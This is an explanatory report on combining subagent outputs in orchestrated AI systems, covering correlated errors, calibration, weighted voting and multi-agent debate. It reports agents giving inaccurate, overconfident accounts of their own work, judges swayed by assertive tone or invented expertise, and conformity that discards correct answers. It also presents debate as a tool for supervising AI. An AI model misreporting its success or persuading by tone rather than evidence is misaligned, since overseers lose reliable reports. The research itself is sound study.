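Here *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts. If each accepts 20% and φ is 0.36, the share that both accept is 9.8%. Lowering φ to 0.26 reduces that share to 8.2%. Keeping φ at 0.36 but lowering *e*₁ and *e*₂ to 15% reduces it from 9.8% to 6.8%.

Gorbett and colleagues compared pairs of models from a set of 15 open-weight models, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation φ from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both models accepted false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

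Diversity among models is most useful when it doesn't require including less accurate ones. When Chen formed groups of three models of unequal quality, the majority answer scored 10 percentage points lower on average than the best member on a hard set of questions. When the models were of similar quality, three different ones scored 2.7 points higher on average than three attempts by the best model.

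Turkmen and colleagues likewise got the best results by choosing strong models from different families. On the medical questions, their five-model groups were wrong 16.3% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the five most accurate models. A method that penalized similarity more heavily picked weak models and did worse.

A developer can partly predict which models will fail together without grading them on the task. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions and measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. If two texts share much of their structure, the program needs little extra space for the second. After adjusting for length and the mix of characters, they found that pairs with more similar answers also shared more wrong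 answers on ten separate benchmarks.

Diversity had a modest effect. Under majority voting, groups of five chosen for diversity gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups not chosen for diversity.

Gorbett and colleagues tried to catch shared errors after the models answered, by asking each model about both a claim and its opposite. In the payments case, the two claims could be "every double charge followed a retry" and "some double charges did not follow a retry". If two subagents each accept both claims, they certainly share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' bias towards saying yes, the method exposed between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models accepted. It can't detect a wrong diagnosis that two subagents both hold consistently, which is the more worrying case for an orchestrator.

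They also trained a detector on the models' internal activity. It ranked a shared error as more suspicious than a true claim about 82% of the time on familiar kinds of data, but this fell to 64–66% on new datasets, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Different prompts, tools and sources

The easiest way to vary the subagents is to give the same model different prompts. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) tested this on competition mathematics by assigning different strategies to repeated attempts, such as starting with small cases or working backwards. The different strategies did not eliminate shared errors. Rewording the prompt also made almost no difference to Kohli's judges, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

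A prompt can help more if it directs the subagent to different evidence. Suppose the payment log records times in the wrong time zone. Three subagents from three developers could all read that log correctly and reach the same false conclusion. A weaker subagent that checked the card processor's records might find the mistake.

A different tool can help in the same way. If a search tool silently returns only the first thousand log entries, every subagent that uses it will miss the same double charges. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that agents that share a model family, document collection, tool or intermediate text may give much less independent information than their separate messages suggest.

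The same paper found that models most readily adopt an outside error when it matches a wrong answer they already find plausible. An orchestrator that runs on the same model as its subagents may therefore find their shared mistake convincing, so its impression that the diagnosis sounds right isn't independent evidence.

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) tested whether models notice that several reports share a source. They showed four models news reports about invented people and asked whether the claims were true. One model, phi4, accepted 21% of false claims after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. A note that all three were reprints of one story had no clear effect on phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the false claims when given the same note.

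Rewording the reports made even Gemini 2.5 Pro accept more false claims, from 76% after three identical reports to 100% after three differently worded ones. It still accepted 36% when a note was included that the reworded reports were rewrites of one story. All four models are old, but the problem is relevant to any orchestrator because subagents normally describe their findings in their own words.

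Comparing the wording of reports won't reliably reveal a common source. Metales and colleagues had three language models rewrite 200 news articles each, and a standard detector of near-identical text linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) studied agents that all read the same feed. The agents accepted a rumour more than half the time, both under majority voting and when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

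None of these studies directly compares changing the model with changing the source. But a new model can only correct mistakes in reading or reasoning, while a new source can also correct mistakes in the evidence. When two subagents have read the same log and agree about what it contains, checking a separate set of records is probably more useful than having a third subagent read the log.

If an orchestrator can't vary its sources, it can still avoid giving extra votes to near-identical models. *Hidden Clones* (2026) proposes giving each model family one vote, so that three versions of one model can't outvote two unrelated models. This method works best when families differ in size, errors are much more alike within families than between them, and each family is usually right.

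### When reports don't fit on a ballot

To count votes, an orchestrator has to know which reports agree. That is easy with multiple-choice answers, but a subagent can write almost anything in a report. Suppose one subagent blames the retry code, another blames the card processor for replying slowly and triggering retries, and a third blames a retry setting that the database upgrade changed. The orchestrator could count these as three votes for a retry problem or as one vote for each of three causes, and each cause needs a different repair.

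The orchestrator has to decide how to group the reports, and its own opinion can influence that decision. If it already favours the retry diagnosis, it may count all three reports as support. If it groups them too strictly, a correct diagnosis that subagents word differently may get fewer votes than a wrong one that they word alike. A report that doesn't discuss the cause shouldn't count as a vote, even if it's consistent with the diagnosis.

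Agreement on a specific detail can be stronger evidence than agreement on a yes-or-no question. If two subagents separately name the same line of code out of thousands, coincidence is unlikely. But both could still be making the same mistake, because the line may look suspicious to any model that reads it. To apply Bayes' rule, the orchestrator has to estimate how likely both subagents would be to name that line if it were harmless, and it can't get that probability from the number of lines in the program.

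The orchestrator can count agreement on a diagnosis more easily if it divides the diagnosis into narrower questions, such as whether a retry came before each double charge and whether any payment appeared twice in the queue. It can then see which facts the subagents agree on and which records they used. But the diagnosis can still be wrong even if they agree on the facts. If the upgrade both slowed the processor's replies and put the payments in the queue twice, a retry could come before every double charge without causing any of them.

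## Do stated confidence and past accuracy show which subagent to believe?

A majority vote counts every subagent equally, even if one is right far more often than the others. An orchestrator could do better by giving reliable subagents more weight, but it has to identify them first. It can look at each subagent's stated confidence in its claim and its past accuracy.

### How much weight should a vote have?

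Suppose a question has two possible answers that are equally likely beforehand, such as whether the retry code is at fault. Each subagent is right with its own probability *p*, whichever answer is true, and their errors are independent. By Bayes' rule, a vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote for the other answer divides them in the same way. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote has a weight of

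*w* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

and the orchestrator should choose the answer with the larger total. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other rule makes fewer errors under these conditions. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, note that only the independence condition is really restrictive.

Suppose a subagent that is right 90% of the time says the retry code is not at fault, while two that are each right 60% of the time say it is. With natural logarithms, the first vote weighs 2.20 and the other two weigh 0.41 each, or 0.81 together. The orchestrator should side with the first subagent, since six of the weaker ones would be needed to outweigh it. Using these weights on every question makes the system right 90% of the time, compared with 79% for a majority vote.

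The weights do harm if the accuracies used to set them are wrong. Suppose a subagent that is right 60% of the time says it is 99% sure, and the orchestrator uses that figure as *p*. Its vote gets a weight of 4.60, more than the combined 4.39 of two subagents that are each right 90% of the time. When those two agree against the third, they are right 98% of the time, yet the orchestrator overrules them. The overconfident subagent decides every question, so the system is right only 60% of the time. A majority vote of the same three would be right 92% of the time.

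### What calibration measures

Stated confidence can safely stand in for *p* only if it is calibrated, so that claims given 80% are true 80% of the time. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort claims into bins by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps in proportion to the number of claims:

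ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *n*) |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where bin *b* holds *n*_b of the *n* claims. If a subagent gives 90% to 60 claims of which 42 are true, and 60% to 40 claims of which 24 are true, the gaps are 0.2 and zero, and the ECE is 0.12.

An agent can have a low ECE even if its confidence scores don't help an orchestrator choose between claims. For example, an agent that always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUROC is 0.5 if the scores are random and 1 if every correct answer has a higher score than every wrong one.

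A subagent can be well calibrated on each finding in a report but not on its conclusion. Suppose a diagnosis needs two findings to be true, and a subagent correctly gives each a 50% chance. Multiplying gives 25%, but if both depend on the same log being accurate, they may be true or false together, in which case the real chance is 50%. If they can't both be true, it is zero. Overconfidence also compounds. When Lin and colleagues multiplied a model's confidence across chains of four questions, the expected calibration error rose from 0.16–0.20 for single answers to 0.36–0.53 for whole chains.

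### Where a confidence score can come from

The easiest method is to ask the subagent how sure it is. An orchestrator can do this with any model, but models tend to give high, round numbers, and training on human preferences can make them more overconfident. Words such as "probably" are even harder to interpret. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) found that the same hedge corresponded to quite different levels of internal confidence on different sets of questions. So an orchestrator can't assume that "probably" means the same in a report about logs as in one about code.

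A model also assigns a probability to every token it writes, and the average can serve as a confidence score without any extra runs. The orchestrator needs access to those probabilities, which some providers don't give. The probabilities also depend partly on wording, so a model that is certain of the answer may still divide its probability between "Paris" and "It's Paris".

Another approach is to run the subagent several times and see how often it reaches the same conclusion. This takes several times as much compute, and it exposes random errors but not a mistake that the subagent makes every time. It is also hard to apply to actions such as database queries, because two different queries can return the same result, and rerunning a query an hour later can change what it returns.

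A separate estimator can learn from finished runs whose outcomes are known. The estimator in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts success from features of an agent's whole run, and it reportedly improved calibration on new tasks and domains without retraining. The harness could run such an estimator on the full record that the orchestrator never sees. Developers can also use known outcomes to train the agent itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trained agents to match their confidence during a task to its eventual outcome, and reports that even a weak agent's confidence became a reliable early signal. Both methods tie the score to real outcomes, which makes them more promising than asking an untrained subagent how confident it is, but someone has to collect those outcomes first.

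### Can agents tell whether a long task succeeded?

An orchestrator mostly needs to know whether a subagent's finished work is right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested how well models can judge this, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which typically require changes to several files. One instance of a model wrote the code, and another instance of the same model estimated the chance that it was correct. The second instance made its estimate before the work, after it, or after a required search for bugs in the finished code.

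| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models greatly overestimated their success, and their estimates barely separated good code from bad. Seeing the finished code didn't seem to help. In one case, the judge put the chance of success at 45% before seeing the code, because the task required knowing an exact setting in the Chromium browser. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing plausible code, but the code failed. With only 100 tasks, the differences between the AUROC scores could easily be due to chance.

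Looking for bugs lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2-Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude Opus 4.5. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the ECE fell only because the estimates dropped by about the same amount for good and bad code. A standard statistical correction of the original estimates lowered its ECE to 0.01. But such a correction can't make the estimates better at ranking good code above bad, so most of the corrected estimates would be close to 35%, whichever piece of code the orchestrator asked about.

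Agreement between the models did not mean they were right. In estimates made before the work began, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

The judges could read the code but not run tests, so a subagent that can test its own work may do better. Newer models may also do better, but higher accuracy doesn't guarantee better calibration. Lin and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro search for answers to 300 questions, and asked it at each step how likely it was to succeed. Gemini succeeded on 71.7% of the questions and the much older Qwen2.5-32B on 65.7%, but Gemini's calibration error was about twice as large (0.248 against 0.125), and it was overconfident at every step.

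### Does a confident tone persuade too much?

In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), making one of two answers sound more assertive shifted judges' choices towards it by 4 to 11 percentage points under the baseline judging method. A second method increased the shift to 8 to 14 points, and a third kept it to at most 2. Explanations can have a similar effect. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) kept the image, question and answer the same and found that an ordinary plausible explanation moved verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion.

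These experiments changed how confidently an answer was presented without changing the answer, so the extra confidence was not evidence that the answer was right. Outside an experiment, an orchestrator could reasonably give weight to confidence if confident subagents were right more often. The results for long programming tasks suggest that confidence and accuracy can be very weakly related, in which case giving confidence even a little weight is too much.

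On four of five datasets, Brown and colleagues found that a confident claim that work had failed overturned more of the judges' correct verdicts than a matching claim that it had succeeded. A subagent that confidently dismisses another subagent's sound work could therefore do more damage than one that praises bad work. A supposed domain expert influenced the judges most, but an earlier AI judge's opinion also had a substantial effect.

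An orchestrator could ask subagents to keep expressions of certainty out of their findings and give their confidence as a number in a separate field. The harness could then correct that number using the subagent's past accuracy before the orchestrator sees it.

### Building a record with known answers

The simplest way to build that record is to give the subagent problems with known answers, such as old payment faults that engineers have explained. If it gets *k* of *m* right, its estimated accuracy is *k*/*m*.

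The log-odds formula can give too much weight to a subagent with a short record. A subagent with five right answers out of five has an estimated accuracy of 100%, so the formula gives it infinite weight. For very short records, Berend and Kontorovich instead use a weight of *k*/*m* − ½, where *k* is the number of right answers out of *m*. This weight can never exceed ½, which is safer but gives an outstanding subagent too little weight.

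A less drastic solution is to treat every accuracy as equally likely before the first test. The weight is then log((*k* + 1)/(*m* − *k* + 1)). Five out of five gives odds of 6 to 1, while 90 out of 100 gives odds of about 8 to 1, so the longer record gets more weight despite its ten mistakes. Even with 20 tests, a subagent that is right 80% of the time will get at least 18 right about one time in five, and could pass for one that is right 90% of the time.

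### Estimating accuracy without known answers

Often nobody knows the right answers. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for this situation in 1979. Applied to subagents that have all answered the same questions, it works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the majority answer to each question as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each subagent's accuracy by comparing its answers with the provisional ones. (The full method estimates how often each subagent gives each answer when another is correct.)
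3. Work out the probability of each answer again, giving more weight to subagents that seem accurate.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

This can work because accurate subagents agree with one another more often than inaccurate ones do. If errors are independent, two subagents with accuracies *p*₁ and *p*₂ agree on a two-way question with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂).

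If three subagents have accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the first and second will agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. If all three do better than chance, no other accuracies would produce those three rates.

Shared errors can make the method rate the least accurate subagents highest. Suppose two subagents use the same faulty log and always give the same answer, which is right 60% of the time. A third uses better records and is right 90% of the time. The pair's answer is always the majority answer, so the first comparison estimates their accuracy at 100%. The third subagent agrees with them only 58% of the time, so the method estimates its accuracy at 58%. Repeating the steps changes nothing, because these estimates fit the data perfectly. Collecting more answers of the same kind would make the wrong estimates more precise without correcting them.

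### When a good record misleads

A subagent's record may also come from easier work than the task at hand. Suppose one subagent has diagnosed 80 easy faults and 20 hard ones, getting 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones right. Another has diagnosed 20 easy faults and 80 hard ones, getting 95% and 60% right. The second is better at both kinds, but its overall accuracy is 67%, compared with 82% for the first, so an orchestrator that looked only at overall accuracy would trust the wrong one.

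An agent's success rate can vary widely with difficulty, even within one set of tasks. In Lin and colleagues' search experiment, Qwen2.5-32B succeeded in 77% of the runs that took three steps but only 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A correction fitted to all the steps together reduced the model's overall calibration error from 0.125 to 0.028 but barely changed its overconfidence late in a run.

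An orchestrator can make some use of this, because the harness can report how long a finished run took. A simple formula that included run length had an AUROC of 0.645, compared with 0.591 for the agent's stated confidence. Part of that advantage comes from runs that reached the limit without giving an answer, which an orchestrator would notice anyway.

A record can also go out of date when a developer changes the model, the prompt or the tools. For the payments fault, the orchestrator would ideally use results from the same set-up on faults involving timing and queues. Such records will usually be short, so relying on more relevant results means having less evidence.

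### Learning from how models agree

In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on voting without knowing any of the correct answers. They call the models' accuracies first-order information. Second-order information is how the models' answers correlate, such as how often one model chooses A when another chooses B, which anyone can measure by giving the models the same questions.

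The "surprisingly popular" rule, which Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed for human crowds in 2017, uses second-order information. Suppose most people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most others to say Philadelphia. More people therefore answer "Harrisburg" than the crowd predicts, and the rule chooses that answer even though it is in the minority.

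Ai and colleagues estimated models' predictions of one another's answers from second-order information instead of asking the models for them. If the models are better than chance and err independently, a correct answer from one makes the same answer from the others less surprising, so the original rule subtracts the most from the answer that deserves the most support. Their "inverse" version subtracts the support that an answer would be expected to have if the other models had answered differently. They prove that the correct answer's average lead is largest under the inverse rule, smaller under voting, and smallest under the original rule, though a larger average lead doesn't always mean more correct answers.

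They also estimated each model's accuracy from second-order information and turned it into a weight. For *K* possible answers, the best weight under their assumptions is log((*K* − 1)*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is the Nitzan–Paroush weight when *K* is 2. These are the results for a team of four models, including GPT-4o:

| Method | Choosing the better of two responses | Four-option knowledge questions | Predicting who will listen to a health message |
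|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Surprisingly popular | 72.3% | 88.3% | 84.6% |
| Inverse version | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Dawid–Skene | 73.1% | 90.1% | 85.5% |
| Weights from estimated accuracy | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model, known afterwards | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The new methods beat voting by about one point or less in most of these comparisons. Across 16 teams, the surprisingly popular rule lost to voting every time on the knowledge questions but won 15 times when choosing between two responses. Ties may explain some of those wins, because four models often split two against two and majority voting then had to choose at random.

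The largest gain came on the health messages, from a team with one strong model and three weak ones. Voting was right 70.1% of the time, and weights based on how often the models agreed raised this to 84.3%. This method scored exactly the same with three other teams that had the same strong model, so it had probably given that model enough weight to decide alone. But a second method, which estimated accuracy by treating the inverse rule's answers as correct, scored only 68.5% with the first team. Without known answers, an orchestrator would have had no sure way to tell which weights to use.

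Weights also did little to correct errors that models shared, as Kohli found with a panel of nine judges. On knowledge questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, Ai and colleagues' weights raised accuracy only from 17.2% to 24.8%.

### Systems that use confidence

Other systems use confidence while the agents are still working. Lin and colleagues describe ReConcile, which adjusts each agent's stated confidence and uses it to weight the final vote, and DebUnc, which attaches the sender's uncertainty to each message so that other agents can discount the message. Agents may ignore these scores or react to them badly, so *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) trains agents to state calibrated confidence and to use it.

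In *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025), GPT-4o mini and a Phi model answered 83.5% of knowledge questions correctly with calibrated confidence scores, compared with 80.1% with raw scores. The raw scores often failed to show which model was more likely to be right.

Even good weights may only slow a wrong majority down. *Remember and Reweight* (2026) proves, in a simplified model of debate, that if each of the *m* agents in a wrong majority gets a weight of α, together they have the influence of α*m* agents. With a weight of one half, six mistaken agents have the influence of three. Weighting by confidence helps only if the mistaken agents are the less confident ones, since the same weights would also hold back a hesitant majority that was right.

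*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang et al., 2026) uses average token probability to decide which agents should exchange answers. It groups agents that agree, lets the most confident member speak for each group, and drops exchanges that seem unlikely to help. With Qwen2.5-14B, this took about half as long as ordinary debate with competitive accuracy, so the main benefit was speed. A score combining confidence and disagreement predicted which exchanges would correct a mistake, with an AUROC of 0.74–0.86. Much of that predictive power may come from disagreement alone, because an agent is unlikely to learn the right answer from another that shares its wrong one.

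*Confidence-Aware Multi-Agent Orchestration for Evaluating Multimodal Rule Compliance* describes the system closest to the payments case. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues had one agent read product descriptions and another examine photographs. If the two disagree about whether the packaging meets a rule, the orchestrator trusts an agent that is highly confident and whose kind of data is usually the best guide to that rule. Otherwise it asks a follow-up question about the point in dispute. The system was right on 89.8% of 216 products, compared with 75.9% when a model merged the two reports. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the follow-up questions. Zhou and colleagues did not test a plain vote, which couldn't have settled a disagreement between two agents.

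In one case, the text agent was unsure whether a package was sealed, while the image agent passed it with medium confidence. The orchestrator asked whether every edge was closed. The image agent looked again, found that the photographs didn't show the bottom or the front, and changed its verdict to "uncertain".

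## Does debate among subagents remove false claims?

In the packaging example, one question from the orchestrator made a subagent look again and withdraw its verdict. Multi-agent debate leaves this questioning to the subagents. It usually works like this:

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. The harness sends each agent the others' answers and reasoning, together with its own previous answer.
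3. Each agent writes a new answer. The second and third steps repeat for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The system takes the majority answer from the last round.

Yilun Du and colleagues proposed this kind of debate in 2023 to improve the factual accuracy and reasoning of language models. They hoped agents would catch one another's mistakes. If this worked in the payments case, the database subagent would mention the double charges that had no retry near them, and the retry subagent would give up its diagnosis.

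The word "debate" covers several arrangements. In peer debate, as in the steps above, the agents revise their answers together and a vote decides the final one. In centralised debate, a central agent reads all the answers and writes a new one each round, much as an orchestrator does when it merges reports. In judged debate, agents argue about a claim before a judge that does not take part. Evidence for one arrangement may not apply to another. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) separates debates that produce an answer from those that help someone oversee an answer, and notes that gains in answer quality depend on the task, the procedure and the baseline.

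### Debate compared with a plain vote

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, asked how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from having several answers to vote on. They ran five copies of the same model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. The plain vote used the agents' first answers and skipped the discussion. These are the average accuracies:

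| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote, no debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Peer debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Peer debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Centralised debate, two rounds | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Voting did best, longer debates did worse than short ones, and centralised debate did worse than a single agent.

The averages for Qwen are a little misleading, though. Voting beat two-round peer debate only on the two mathematics benchmarks, by 99% to 76% on arithmetic and by 94.0% to 88.7% on school mathematics. On the other five benchmarks, debate won four times and tied once, with an average lead of 1.3 points. The poor result for centralised debate also comes mainly from mathematics. With Llama, voting won on five of the seven benchmarks.

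Some of the earlier enthusiasm for debate may have come from how researchers extracted the answers. When Choi and colleagues used an older extraction method on the school mathematics problems, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. When they told agents to mark their final answer clearly, voting scored higher. An extraction program that misses correct answers in the first round makes later rounds look like an improvement.

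### Why discussion may leave accuracy unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. Each agent keeps a tally of points for each possible answer and chooses each answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the points. When an agent reads another agent's answer, it adds one point to that answer.

Suppose an agent has three points for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so its belief in the right answer is 3/5. It then reads an answer from an identical agent. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the belief rises to 4/6. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the belief falls to 3/6. The average belief after the update is

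0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6,

exactly where it started. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected value after the next step always equals its present value. The same calculation applies to every later round, so in this model a longer debate doesn't make an agent any more likely to be right.

Debate can still change the group's answer, because agents that read the same messages tend to move together. Suppose five agents are each right with probability 0.6, independently. A majority vote is right 68% of the time. If debate makes all five give the same answer without changing how often each is right, the group is right only 60% of the time. Voting gains from differences between the agents' errors, and debate removes those differences. (On questions that mislead most agents, where voting makes things worse, the effect is reversed.)

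The theorem depends on two assumptions. First, each agent's belief in the right answer must match the average belief among the agents it reads, including itself. This holds if all the agents start out identical and read all the answers. Second, each answer must add the same amount to the tally, whatever reasons come with it.

A good argument violates the second assumption. If right answers come with a convincing log entry and so add two points instead of one, the average belief rises to 0.6 × 5/7 + 0.4 × 3/6, or about 0.63. If wrong answers are more persuasive and add two points, it falls to about 0.57. The theorem therefore shows that agents who merely count answers gain nothing from debate. Debate among similar agents can still help, but only if right answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

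In the experiments, the agents' average accuracy stayed fairly flat from one debate round to the next, as the martingale model predicts. But on arithmetic, single Qwen agents were right 81.4% of the time, while the debating agents averaged only 54.0% in the first round that Choi and colleagues report. The first exchange seems to have made the agents less accurate, whereas the model predicts no change in their expected accuracy.

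### Revising without peers

Debate gives agents both new messages and another chance to think. To separate these effects, *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared a three-round debate among ten copies of one model with two controls. In the first, isolated self-correction, each agent revised its answer without seeing the others' answers. In the second, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text alone makes a difference. All three conditions ended with a vote among the ten agents.

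| Questions | Model | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| Mathematics | Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| Mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Science, logic and accounting | Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

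Self-correction beat debate every time, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. On mathematics, Qwen did better after reading about unrelated problems than after reading about the one it was solving. The text about unrelated problems was still coherent mathematics, so it may have contained useful methods.

Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction, mostly because each agent had to read the output of nine others. On a typical mathematics problem, the ten Qwen agents wrote about 2,400 tokens in either condition, but read about 15,800 in debate and 3,100 in self-correction.

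Bertalanič and Fortuna blame conformity for much of the damage. In the most extreme case among these models, 85.5% of agents gave the answer that had been most common among their peers in the previous round. That figure includes agents that already held the answer, so it does not measure how many gave in to pressure. On the same questions, 87.2% of agents had agreed with the most common answer before any discussion.

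The loss of right answers is a better sign of harm. On the science, logic and accounting questions, at least one Qwen agent still had the right answer 74.3% of the time after debate, compared with 87.7% after self-correction. If a lone dissenting agent changes its answer during debate, the orchestrator no longer has a dissenting report to investigate.

The final vote can also discard a right answer. On mathematics, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer 53.0% of the time after debate, but the vote chose it only 20.7% of the time, a loss of 32.3 points. The Ministral agents abandoned 70.0% of their correct answers after reading their peers' responses, apparently because the extra material confused them. Conformity doesn't explain this well, because the agents agreed less after debate than after self-correction. The vote also loses right answers without debate. On the other set of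 questions, it lost 24.3 points for Llama after debate and 41.7 after self-correction, partly because of lucky guesses.

Both studies mainly tested models with seven or eight billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), but orchestrators usually run on far more capable models. The few tests on other models had mixed results. When Choi and colleagues used three GPT-4 agents, one round of debate scored within a point of voting on all four benchmarks. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, debate scored 58.6% on mathematics and self-correction scored 63.0%. With a small model trained to reason at length, debate scored higher than self-correction on the science, logic and accounting questions (90% to 87%) and lower on mathematics (72.0% to 73.6%). These last tests used only 100 questions each, so such small differences could easily be luck.

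### What agreement is worth after a debate

Even if debate slightly improves the answer, it can make the agents' agreement less informative. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compared three debating agents with three that revised alone for the same number of rounds, again using small models. Debate was about one percentage point more accurate than the initial vote for two of the three models and showed no clear gain for the third. But the share of cases where all three agents gave the same wrong answer was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points higher after debate than after revising alone.

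In a longer, twelve-round version, Batra and colleagues looked at questions on which the agents had disagreed at first. By the end, three debating agents had an effective number of votes between 1.02 and 1.07, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that revised alone. The debating agents' unanimous answer was therefore hardly stronger evidence than one agent's answer.

Most of these agreements were also predictable. When a group that had split two to one became unanimous within three rounds, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. Counting the first answers would usually have given the orchestrator the same conclusion with less computation, and would have kept a record that one subagent disagreed.

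Batra and colleagues tested when agents change their minds by making them answer right after reading their peers' messages, before writing any reasoning of their own. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer, 65.4% already gave the new answer at this point, compared with 22.3% when agents revised alone. Much of the reasoning in a debate may therefore justify a decision the agent has already made.

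However, the agents also considered their peers' reasoning rather than just counting votes. When the researchers separated the peers' reasoning from their stated answers, the reasoning influenced Qwen about twice as much as the answers did. This means good arguments could persuade agents, but so could bad arguments that sound good.

### Giving right answers an advantage

Choi and colleagues tested a version of debate in which agents could not change an answer once they had it right. With Qwen, five rounds of this debate reached 82.9% accuracy, compared with 76.9% for voting. The method needs an answer key, so they also tried a practical substitute in which agents kept any answer that matched the majority. This raised the accuracy of two-round debate to about 76%, still slightly worse than a plain vote.

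An orchestrator can sometimes do better than follow the majority, because subagents can test some findings. If the database subagent reproduces a double charge with retries switched off, the orchestrator can treat that result as settled before the discussion starts. The other subagents can then debate what the result means, but they can't persuade the database subagent to abandon it.

Other designs protect minority views. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) selects which messages to pass on so that agents keep seeing different positions. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* generates more answers than it needs and starts the debate with the most varied ones, which makes it more likely that at least one is right. It also uses its trained confidence scores in the debate. If confidence correlates with correctness, the average belief moves towards the right answer instead of staying the same. The combination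 beat both ordinary debate and majority voting on six benchmarks, but it requires extra answers and special training.

Mixing models sometimes helps a lot. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's mathematics test, a team of Llama and Ministral agents scored 62.0% after debate, compared with 39.3% for Llama alone and 20.7% for Ministral. The mixed team scored 50.0% when its members revised separately, so the discussion seems to have contributed. But a team of Qwen and Llama agents scored 33.7%, far below the 58.8% for Qwen alone, and neither mixed team beat its best member on the other questions.

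Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, directly measured whether right answers are more persuasive. They gave some AI judges a true belief about a topic and others a false one, then had panels of seven discuss a question. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6%. In panels of different models, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered the identical panels' accuracy.

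The mixed panels included stronger models and assigned each judge a persona, so variety may not be the only cause. Still, the mixed panels met the martingale argument's condition that the truth have an advantage, and the identical panels did not.

### Arguing before an orchestrator

In judged debate, the orchestrator can act as the judge, and the subagents don't have to agree. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this form of debate in 2018 to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. It suits an orchestrator that can't see what its subagents have seen, because each debater has a reason to bring up evidence that the other left out.

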